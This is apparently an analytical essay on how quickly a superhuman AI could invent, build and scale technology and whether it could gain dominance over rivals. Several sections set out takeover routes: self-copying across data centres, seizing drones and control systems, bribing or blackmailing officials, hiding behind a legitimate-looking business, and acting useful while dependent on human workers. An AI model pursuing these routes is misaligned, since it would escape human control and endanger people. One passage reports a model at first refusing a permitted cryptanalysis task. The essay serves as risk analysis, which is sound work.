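AlphaFold 2 replaced a great many new experiments by making better use of old ones. Predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence once seemed to require simulating its atoms. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program predicted the shapes of most proteins very accurately without doing so. It could do this only because biologists had kept a large collection of earlier results to learn from, about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century.

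### Getting it right the first time

Human engineers have occasionally built something very new that worked the first time. American physicists were so sure the uranium bomb would work that they used it on Hiroshima without a full test. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, whose design was more difficult, so they tested one in New Mexico first. They had spent years measuring the materials for both bombs.

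In 1954, the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers included some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew the relevant laws, but they had overlooked one nuclear reaction. The bomb still worked, but a mistake of that size would have stopped most machines from working.

Computer chips may be a better guide to ordinary engineering, because designers simulate them more thoroughly than almost anything else. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a fully working chip from the first manufacturing run. Many of the faults were logic errors, which a better reasoner might well have caught. An AI could probably raise that 14% a great deal by reasoning alone, but it would have less of an advantage with manufacturing faults.

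### A proof that a computer can check in three minutes

Mathematics needs no experiments, so it shows what AI can do without waiting for a laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim about how the prime numbers are spread out that had been open since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

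The published proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library did so within a day and declared their "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

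One independent program checked the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. People will take much longer to understand it. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge has not released it, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). An AI can evidently produce correct work faster than people can follow it, which matters for anyone hoping to supervise what it invents.

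Algorithms are much the same, because a proof can establish how fast they run. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, reported on his blog that the three had credited AI with all the main ideas, which they had then checked, simplified and clarified.

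Neither result gives anyone much power. Earlier algorithms were already so close to the limit that the new one will probably save little time in practice. But the results make it hard to argue that AI lacks the reasoning ability for major discoveries. Where AI is progressing more slowly in other sciences, the need for physical tests is a more likely explanation than it was a few years ago.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

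Codebreaking needs only computers, but unlike most mathematics it has obvious uses in a conflict. HAWK was a proposed digital signature system, which would let computers prove a message is genuine even if someone built a powerful quantum computer. Its designers included researchers at Leiden and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards.

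*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. No real system used HAWK, and the attack remains impractical against its larger keys.

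The model's second result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first refused to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible, and a researcher had to keep encouraging it to look for new ideas. It then found the attack in about a week. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, whereas they could check the attack on HAWK by running it.

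Anthropic expects checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography as models produce more results than people can validate. Checking would be less of an obstacle for an AI acting on its own, because it could try an attack and see whether it works, without having to convince researchers and the public as a company does.

### Thirty-five proteins that stuck

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is a good test of how far reasoning can replace experiment, because a computer can propose a shape in minutes but only a laboratory experiment can show whether it binds.

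On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a protein-design test of general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five targets and designed small proteins to bind them, using reasoning and ordinary computer code. Specialised biology programs then supplied the chemical sequences and selected the candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, about 11%, bound their targets.

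The success rate varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successful designs for the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), but some targets are much harder than others, so that rate isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6's.

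In a second experiment, the models started from antibodies and related proteins that already worked. They wrote new sequences for the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound (70%). For five antibodies already in medical use, 179 of 272 altered fragments still bound (66%). These rates are far higher than the earlier 11%, presumably mainly because nature or earlier researchers had already solved most of the problem. An AI that modifies a working design should need many fewer tests than one that starts from scratch.

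Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. A useful protein must also be stable, avoid affecting other targets, have the right effect and do no harm, and each of these needs further tests. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an account of earlier work on proteins that help turn ordinary cells into stem cells, OpenAI says that tests run only on a computer are "often of limited value". Such tests can't show whether a better score means a more useful protein.

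### What a success rate of 11% implies

If each design has an 11% chance of working, nobody needs to test them one at a time. The chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − (1 − 0.11)^*n*

which passes 95% at 26 designs and 99% at 40. A laboratory can test hundreds at once, so one round is normally enough. Even for the hardest of OpenAI's targets, where perhaps one design in 64 worked, about 190 designs would give a 95% chance of success.

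So a low success rate doesn't by itself make progress slow. Much depends on whether a machine's parts can be tested separately. Testing 40 designs for each of ten parts would take 400 tests, all in one round, and give about a 90% chance of finding at least one good version of every part. The prospects are much worse if the parts can be tested only in the complete machine. The table gives the chance that a complete machine works at the first attempt, assuming that parts fail independently.

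| Parts that must all work | 11% chance for each | 70% chance for each | 99% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 34% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 in 4 billion | 3% | 90% |

An AI whose designs were 99% reliable could build quite complicated things with hardly any testing. At 11%, or even 70%, it would have to work in stages, testing small pieces before combining them. If each stage depended on measurements from the last, ten stages with month-long tests would take ten months.

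This is a more precise version of Soares's claim that understanding pays off suddenly. Raising each part's chance of working from 70% to 99% makes a ten-part machine about thirty times more likely to work. The protein results can't show how soon an AI could reach 99% for parts that have no close relatives in nature.

### Robots, crystals and patients

An AI could also shorten each round of experiments by running the laboratory itself. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays, while software chooses what to try next. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. The software had often misidentified a disordered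 form of a known material as the ordered new compound that was the target.

The robots saved time, but measurements also need interpretation, and a laboratory that misreads its results can quickly go in the wrong direction. Better reasoning might fix this weakness, since the human critics found the errors in the same data.

Researchers have predicted far more new crystals than they have tested. Google DeepMind's program GNoME identified about 380,000 apparently stable new ones in 2023, and its developers counted 736 that laboratories had independently made. Materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. A prediction that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it or what it could be used for.

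An experiment from early 2026 made faster progress on a narrower task. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40%. The model could try thousands of mixtures at once, but it still needed several rounds because each set of results changed what was worth trying next.

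Medicine is slower because drugs must finally be tested in people. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best-documented cases of AI in drug discovery. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. The first volunteers took it in late 2021, and a 12-week trial with 71 patients produced results three years later. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, so larger trials still have to confirm the benefit.

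A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of clinical trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with the usual 40–65%. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, the AI molecules succeeded about 40% of the time, much like other drugs. The numbers were small, with only ten molecules in the second phase. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting what they will do for a disease. Predicting that depends on how the whole body responds, which biologists understand much less well than they understand single proteins.

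An AI seeking dominance would face the same difficulty as medical researchers if its plans depended on how a complicated living system would respond. It would therefore have good reason to prefer technologies it could test on a computer or in small, simple pieces.

### Drexler's assemblers

Molecular manufacturing is the hardest case to judge, because no one has built it and its supporters expect so much from it. The main technical treatment is the engineer Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. Drexler proposed machines that would instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, an approach called mechanosynthesis. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks, and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand.

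Machines built from diamond-like materials would be strong as well as precise. Fairly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, while the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond are at least ten times stronger. Drexler designed machine parts from such stiff materials, including a set of gears with only about 3,500 atoms. He calculated that a system of molecular machines could build a copy of itself in about an hour. Robert Freitas later used similar methods to design an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural cell. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this exact design would work, but they think it shows how far biology is from the physical limits.

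Drexler chose stiff parts partly because he could calculate how they would behave. For example, he imagined computers made of sliding rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than tiny electronic ones. This is a sensible answer to titotal's worry about simulation. But predictable designs can still be hard to build, and most of the objections are about building them.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made two objections to Eric Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. Controlling a reaction means controlling several neighbouring atoms at once, and Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around them. He argued that the fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions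 without them.

Smalley then argued that enzymes work in water and could never make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, and would move reactive molecules mechanically. Smalley never showed that this was impossible, though Drexler had no working machine to demonstrate it. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might be. It recommended funding experimental demonstrations, so it evidently didn't think more theory would settle the matter.

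Scientists have built impressive things at the molecular scale, but they are still far from building an assembler. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, at a temperature close to absolute zero. In 2013 a team under David Leigh at Manchester made a small artificial molecule that travels along a track and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome can add 20 a second, nearly a million times faster. Other chemists can fold DNA into almost any small shape.

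Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with ribosomes, which would make new proteins. Those proteins would build more precise tools, which would eventually work with stronger materials. AI already designs new proteins, so the first step no longer seems fanciful. But a protein that sticks to a target is much simpler than a set of proteins that work together as a machine tool. titotal thinks that designing even the first such protein factory with almost no experiments is probably beyond any practical calculation, because the designer must predict both the shapes of the parts and how they affect one another and their surroundings.

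Yudkowsky and Soares think reasoning could mostly solve the problem, and titotal thinks it mostly couldn't, but neither side has estimated how many rounds of testing would be needed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that hardly anyone has attempted such an estimate, for this or any other advanced technology. It quotes Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would likely have molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, within a year or two. To test such predictions, Epoch suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and working out each step in developing it.

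Epoch also gives examples of people who reasoned correctly about machines that did not yet exist. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets with liquid fuel could go fast enough to leave the Earth and that gunpowder rockets could not. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before anyone had a satellite in the right orbit. Both men needed little more than known physics and calculation. But no rocket reached space until 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and by then many engines had exploded.

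## How fast new designs could be built in quantity

A single prototype gives its inventor very little power. An army can ignore an excellent new drone until someone makes thousands of them. The number needed varies widely. Two atomic bombs were enough to transform a war, but replacing the world's miners and electricians would take many millions of robots.

Doubling time is the best measure of how quickly those copies could appear. Suppose an AI controls a thousand machines that can build more of their own kind, and it wants a million. It needs about ten doublings, because 2^10 = 1,024. That takes ten years if the number of machines doubles every year, ten months if it doubles every month, and ten days if it doubles every day. Going from a million to a billion takes about ten more doublings.

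In general, growing from *M* machines to *N* takes

delay + doubling time × log₂(*N* ÷ *M*)

where the delay is the time needed to get the first self-copying set of machines working. The starting number matters surprisingly little. An AI that starts with a hundred machines instead of a thousand needs only three or four extra doublings. The doubling time matters far more, and much of the dispute about pace comes down to which one applies. MIRI's writers think of algae and expect days, while their critics think of car factories and expect years.

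### From 224,000 years to less than a day

Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the last two million years. In his 2000 revision, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 909 years once they farmed. The curve's doubling time for industry was 6.3 years. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years, but Hanson treated the change from farming to industry as still under way, so growth had not yet reached its full industrial rate.

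Each change made growth more than a hundred times faster. Hanson calculated that another change of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks.

That forecast rests on very few cases, and one of them is the growth of animal brains before there was any economy. A different curve that fitted the same data almost as well gave anything from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's method also gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next change, and both passed without one. The economy's doubling time hasn't moved towards 6.3 years either. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026. At those rates it doubles in 20 to 23 years. The history is good evidence that doubling times can fall a hundredfold, but it doesn't reliably indicate when they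 will fall or where they will stop.

Algae already copy themselves in far less than a week. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that small machines generally work faster than large ones. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. A tiny factory has less to build and its parts move shorter distances, so it can copy itself much faster than a large one.

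A gram of algae that doubled every day would weigh about a million tonnes after 40 days. Real algae run out of light or nutrients long before that. Any self-copying machine would likewise be unable to keep multiplying faster than its supplies arrive.

### What factories manage now

The number of ordinary factory robots is growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

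Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60% of those robots were for entertainment, research or producing training data, and only 13%, fewer than 3,000, were for use in manufacturing.

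Computing power is growing quickly from a much larger base. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total stock tripled in 2025. Electricity generation is growing more slowly. The think tank Ember found that the world's solar output doubled in the three years to 2024, but total generation grew only about 4% in 2024.

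The table puts these beside wartime production, using doubling times calculated from Denain and Rivière's growth rates.

| What grew | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| World economy, hunting era | 224,000 years |
| World economy, farming era | 909 years |
| World economy, 2025–26 | 20–23 years |
| World electricity generation, 2024 | 18 years |
| Factory robots in use, 2025 | 8 years |
| Solar electricity, 2021–24 | 3 years |
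| US and EU output of artillery shells, Ukraine war | 16 months |
| Soviet tank output, Second World War | 13 months |
| New AI computing capacity, since 2024 | 9 months |
| US fighter aircraft output, Second World War | 8 months |
| Humanoid robot output, 2022–25 | 6 months |
| US tank output, Second World War | under 6 months |
| Algae | under a day |

Most of the industries that doubled within a year did so partly by taking resources from something else. American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Chipmakers now make AI chips on production lines that could have made other chips. An industry that uses a thousandth of the economy's capacity can double about ten times this way before it has taken everything. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy can build new capacity.

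Wartime growth rates are a bad guide to how quickly an AI could make the economy a thousand times larger, but a better guide to how quickly it could arm itself, because a decisive arsenal might use only a small part of existing industry. The world already made about 16 million drones in 2025, mostly for civilian use. Ukraine's production of small piloted attack drones began in workshops, without purpose-built factories, and the war pushed it above two million a year. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year three years after a large jump in demand.

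### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages they expect once AI can do all the thinking that industry needs.

1. AIs direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could then double about once a year.
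3. Very small machines build things from molecules. These might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The first stage could start soonest because it needs no new hardware. Its gains would have to come from better management, better designs and people moving from office work to physical work. A tenfold gain from those alone seems optimistic. The third stage depends on molecular manufacturing, which may not be feasible. Davidson and Hadshar support this stage with the example of living cells and with experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

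The experience-curve argument is stronger than it may look, but it runs into physical limits. Suppose each doubling of output cut the next doubling time by 20%. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to a week after about 18 doublings, which would take only about five years in total. But output would by then have grown more than 200,000-fold. If the robot industry started out using a thousandth of the world's present energy use, and its energy use per machine stayed the same, powering it would then require covering most of the world's land with solar panels. Weekly doubling would therefore require machines that use far less energy, or an industry that starts very small. Davidson and MacAskill discuss such resource limits, along with the case for weekly doubling, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

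One reader of the essay suggests using biology to avoid the supply chains. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, so engineers might breed something similar and merge the small creatures into large working robots. But the flies can grow this fast only with a steady supply of food, and nobody knows how to combine insects into a machine that digs mines.

The yearly figure for the second stage has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates it from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of that machinery need aluminium. Binder replaces workers with robots and chips, then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. He finds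 that they could double in size about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

An economy doubles in a year if its factories make new equipment worth about 70% of their own value per year, beyond replacing what wears out, and all of it goes into further growth. Today's economy can't do this because a new factory is useless without workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, reinvesting far more would be profitable. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

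Binder's estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology, but bold in assuming robots that can do every industrial job. Growth would also start slowly because those robots do not exist yet. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, starting from today's economy. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

### Mines, permits and chip plants

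Construction time is the most basic limit. Suppose an economy could double every year if new plants could be built instantly. If each plant took two years to build, the economy would double every two years instead. To keep doubling every year, it would need three plants under construction for every one in operation.

Car and robot factories can be built in less than two years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited funding. Similar plants usually take two years or more in the West, although converting an old car factory can take as little as six months.

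Chip plants take longer to build. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that those built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building in Arizona in April 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. The most advanced plants also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. An AI could probably improve chip designs faster than anyone could build new plants to make the chips.

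Some parts are scarce even though no fundamental obstacle prevents making more of them. Humanoid robots need reducers, which are precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking.

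Mines look like the worst delay. The International Energy Agency reported in 2021 that major mines had taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to production. But construction took only about two and a half of those years, and exploration and studies took most of the rest. Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would hardly slow growth. This argument addresses the cost of minerals better than the delay in getting them.

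How much the wait for new mines matters depends on what the AI is building. A billion humanoid robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, equal to about 3% of the steel the world makes in a year. They might also need two million tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly eight years of present production. Existing mines could supply a large robot army if someone designed motors that used fewer magnets, but an economy a thousand times larger than today's would need new mines of almost every kind.

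Permits and power connections often take longer than construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of about two and a half years for a large power transformer. Some companies have found ways to avoid such delays. In 2024 xAI set up a large data centre in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, running gas turbines on the site while it waited for more power from the grid. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

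Binder doubts that regulation could stop the build-out, because the profits would be enormous and a robot industry rejected in one place could move to another. This is plausible for companies and governments that build openly. An AI acting in secret could ignore permits, but it couldn't hide a copper mine or a chip plant. It would need a government's protection, or a business that looked legitimate, while it built.

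Nearly all these figures describe industry as people run it now. A superhuman engineer could simplify the designs, share parts between machines and put the steps in a better order. That could plausibly cut the doubling time from years to about a year. Cutting it to weeks seems to require a different kind of machine, and the only working examples are biological.

### Taking over what already exists

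An AI might gain a lot of power without building anything, because software can spread faster than factories can make things. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all, and it disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

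Slammer was only 376 bytes long. A leading AI model is likely to take up hundreds of billions of bytes or more, and it needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Copying it would still be quick, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. But the available chips would limit how many copies could run, so even Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would have to run mostly in large data centres that people own. Copying could make an AI very hard to get rid of, and it could let the AI steal secrets or shut down services in many countries at once, but it would not give the AI a way to do physical work.

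An AI system could get some of the machines it needs by taking over existing ones. There are five million factory robots, but most are bolted to the floor and do one job. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots that Denain and Rivière count for 2025 are vacuum cleaners. Military drones, cars and industrial control systems would be much more useful to an attacker. An AI that controlled them could make threats, commit sabotage and perhaps launch a sudden attack, but people could unplug or destroy many of them within days. It would also lose machines as they broke down, unless somebody repaired them.

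An AI with money could hire people, who are by far the largest existing workforce. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. Large manufacturers already employ more people than that. The workers would not need to know that an AI was making the decisions, and those who did know would not necessarily object.

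An AI could also work through a government, either as the kind of adviser Kokotajlo imagines or by blackmailing or bribing the right officials. Of these shortcuts, only this one could support lasting dominance over a whole country before robots replaced workers. Kings and dictators have ruled for decades while depending completely on people who could, in principle, have stopped work together.

| Route | How quickly it could spread | Dominance it could support |
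|---|---|---|
| Copying software | Minutes to days | Survival and disruption, with little physical control |
| Seizing machines | Hours to days | Threats and sabotage until people disconnect or destroy them |
| Hiring or persuading people | Months to years | Lasting rule, as long as enough people obey |
| Building robots and factories | Years, or less with very small machines | Lasting rule even if people refuse to work |

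### Who would mend the power lines?

Without human workers, an AI's electricity would probably fail first. Gas power stations usually store little fuel on site and depend on steady pipeline deliveries. Coal stations may have enough fuel for a couple of months, but someone has to keep the plant running and repair power lines after storms. A large grid might start to break down within days without workers, and few parts of it would last for months.

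Chips would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the processors or their memory caused 220 of those interruptions. Even if all 220 had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, about half the chips would still work after seven years at that rate. A data centre needs constant repairs to run one enormous job, but separate copies of an AI could keep running when the chips running other copies failed.

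An extreme scenario from online debates tests how little equipment an AI would need to survive. Everyone dies at once, leaving a brilliant AI on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search empty houses for more chips and panels, and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last about 30 years, and the AI needs no grid. If its robots doubled every year, two would become two million in 20 years. If they doubled every five years, that would take a century, and most of the panels and chips would wear out first. To survive, the AI must copy its equipment faster than it wears out, and eventually make new chips. It might make them with electron beams, which draw very fine patterns but work far too slowly for today's chip companies.

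An AI that wanted to keep its data centres would need many more robots. Denain and Rivière think five to ten million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a huge jump in demand, assuming ordinary human managers are in charge and few robots build other robots. If output reached ten million a year and then doubled annually, the total built would pass 100 million about six years after the jump. A robot running around the clock works as many hours as four people, so 100 million robots as skilful as the people they replaced could do about as much as 400 million workers, roughly half the number now employed in the world's factories, mines, utilities and building sites.

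On these assumptions, an AI would depend on human workers for about three to ten years after robots became good enough to replace them. It would be closer to three years if the AI needed only its own power stations, data centres and chip plants, and closer to ten if shortages of parts or delays in permits slowed it down. Machines that copied themselves like algae could shorten this to months or less. Robots are not good enough yet. Denain and Rivière wrote in April 2026 that most humanoids still couldn't do much useful work.

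During those years, an AI that killed or badly disrupted the workforce would cut off its own electricity. If it understood this, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, and to help them build robots. To observers, its behavior would look much like that of an AI that was simply useful to businesses.

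## Whether rivals and defenders would keep up

While an AI still depended on human workers, other people and other AIs would have time to study its inventions and copy them. Humans never had this problem with animals. Wolves might learn to avoid people with spears, but they couldn't make spears themselves, so spears kept working for thousands of years. Human rivals can copy a weapon within a few years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

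People might not understand an AI's inventions well enough to copy them, but another AI only a few months behind probably would. It might not even need the design, because it could learn that a machine is possible by seeing it work. Whether the leading AI could gain dominance therefore depends heavily on how long its lead lasts and what it can do in that time.

### What six months would be worth

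Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a short lead could be enough to take over the world if progress were fast. He was answering people who expected AI to develop gradually in many places at once, so that no project could get far ahead. They often cited Christiano, who had said the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that speed for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

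Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He gives Germany in 1939 roughly a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country ever had the chance to do this, because none got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress becomes ten times as fast, 30 years of progress will take three years, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, less than four months.

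When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length represents proportionally more progress. If progress becomes ten times faster, for example, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the old rate.

| Speed of progress | A six-month lead is worth | Lead worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 1 year | 15 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 50 years | under 4 months |

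Kokotajlo wrote that six months of progress at 10 to 100 times the old rate would equal 15 to 150 years at the old rate, but the correct figures are 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress became at least 60 times as fast.

The threshold is a guess. Germany's army in 1939 relied on foreign trade for much of its oil and ore. If that army had fought in 1910, when the world produced far less oil, Germany's enemies could have blockaded its ports until its tanks and aircraft ran out of fuel. Similarly, if an AI had designs decades ahead of everyone else's, there might be nobody who could supply the materials to build them.

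### Two cars joining a motorway

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his "original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas that only the leader has with a lead measured in the time rivals will need to find them. When everyone's research speeds up, rivals find the same number of ideas sooner, so the lead in time shrinks.

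Suppose the leader has 60 secret ideas and its nearest rival finds ten a month, which gives the leader a six-month lead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a month and the leader still has only 60 secrets, the lead falls to about 18 days. At ten times the old speed, the rival makes as much progress in those 18 days as it used to make in six months. To keep a six-month lead, which would now equal five years of progress at the old speed, the leader would need 600 secret ideas.

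Whether rivals keep up therefore depends largely on where the leader gets its new ideas. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that starts three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead in distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks sharply.

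Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion, that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, by taking over from inside through lobbying, activism and some trickery, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company.

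### Spies, customers and copycats

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton business in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America with the designs memorized. Within a few years he had a working mill in Rhode Island.

Kokotajlo expects an AI company to keep secrets better than Britain did, because it has to guard only one organisation for a few years. He also doubts that spying would speed up as much as research, since it would still involve humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb.

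That comparison probably makes leads look too secure. The Soviet Union spent much of the four years producing plutonium, but someone who steals the file containing a trained AI needs only suitable chips to run it, so one theft could end a lead of any length.

Selling an AI also gives away some of what its developer knows. Customers can find out what it does well, and rivals can train their own systems on its answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. A company could avoid this by selling nothing, and in 2019 Kokotajlo thought investors or a parent company might fund such a company for about five years. But developers now need so much money for chips that few could go without customers for that long.

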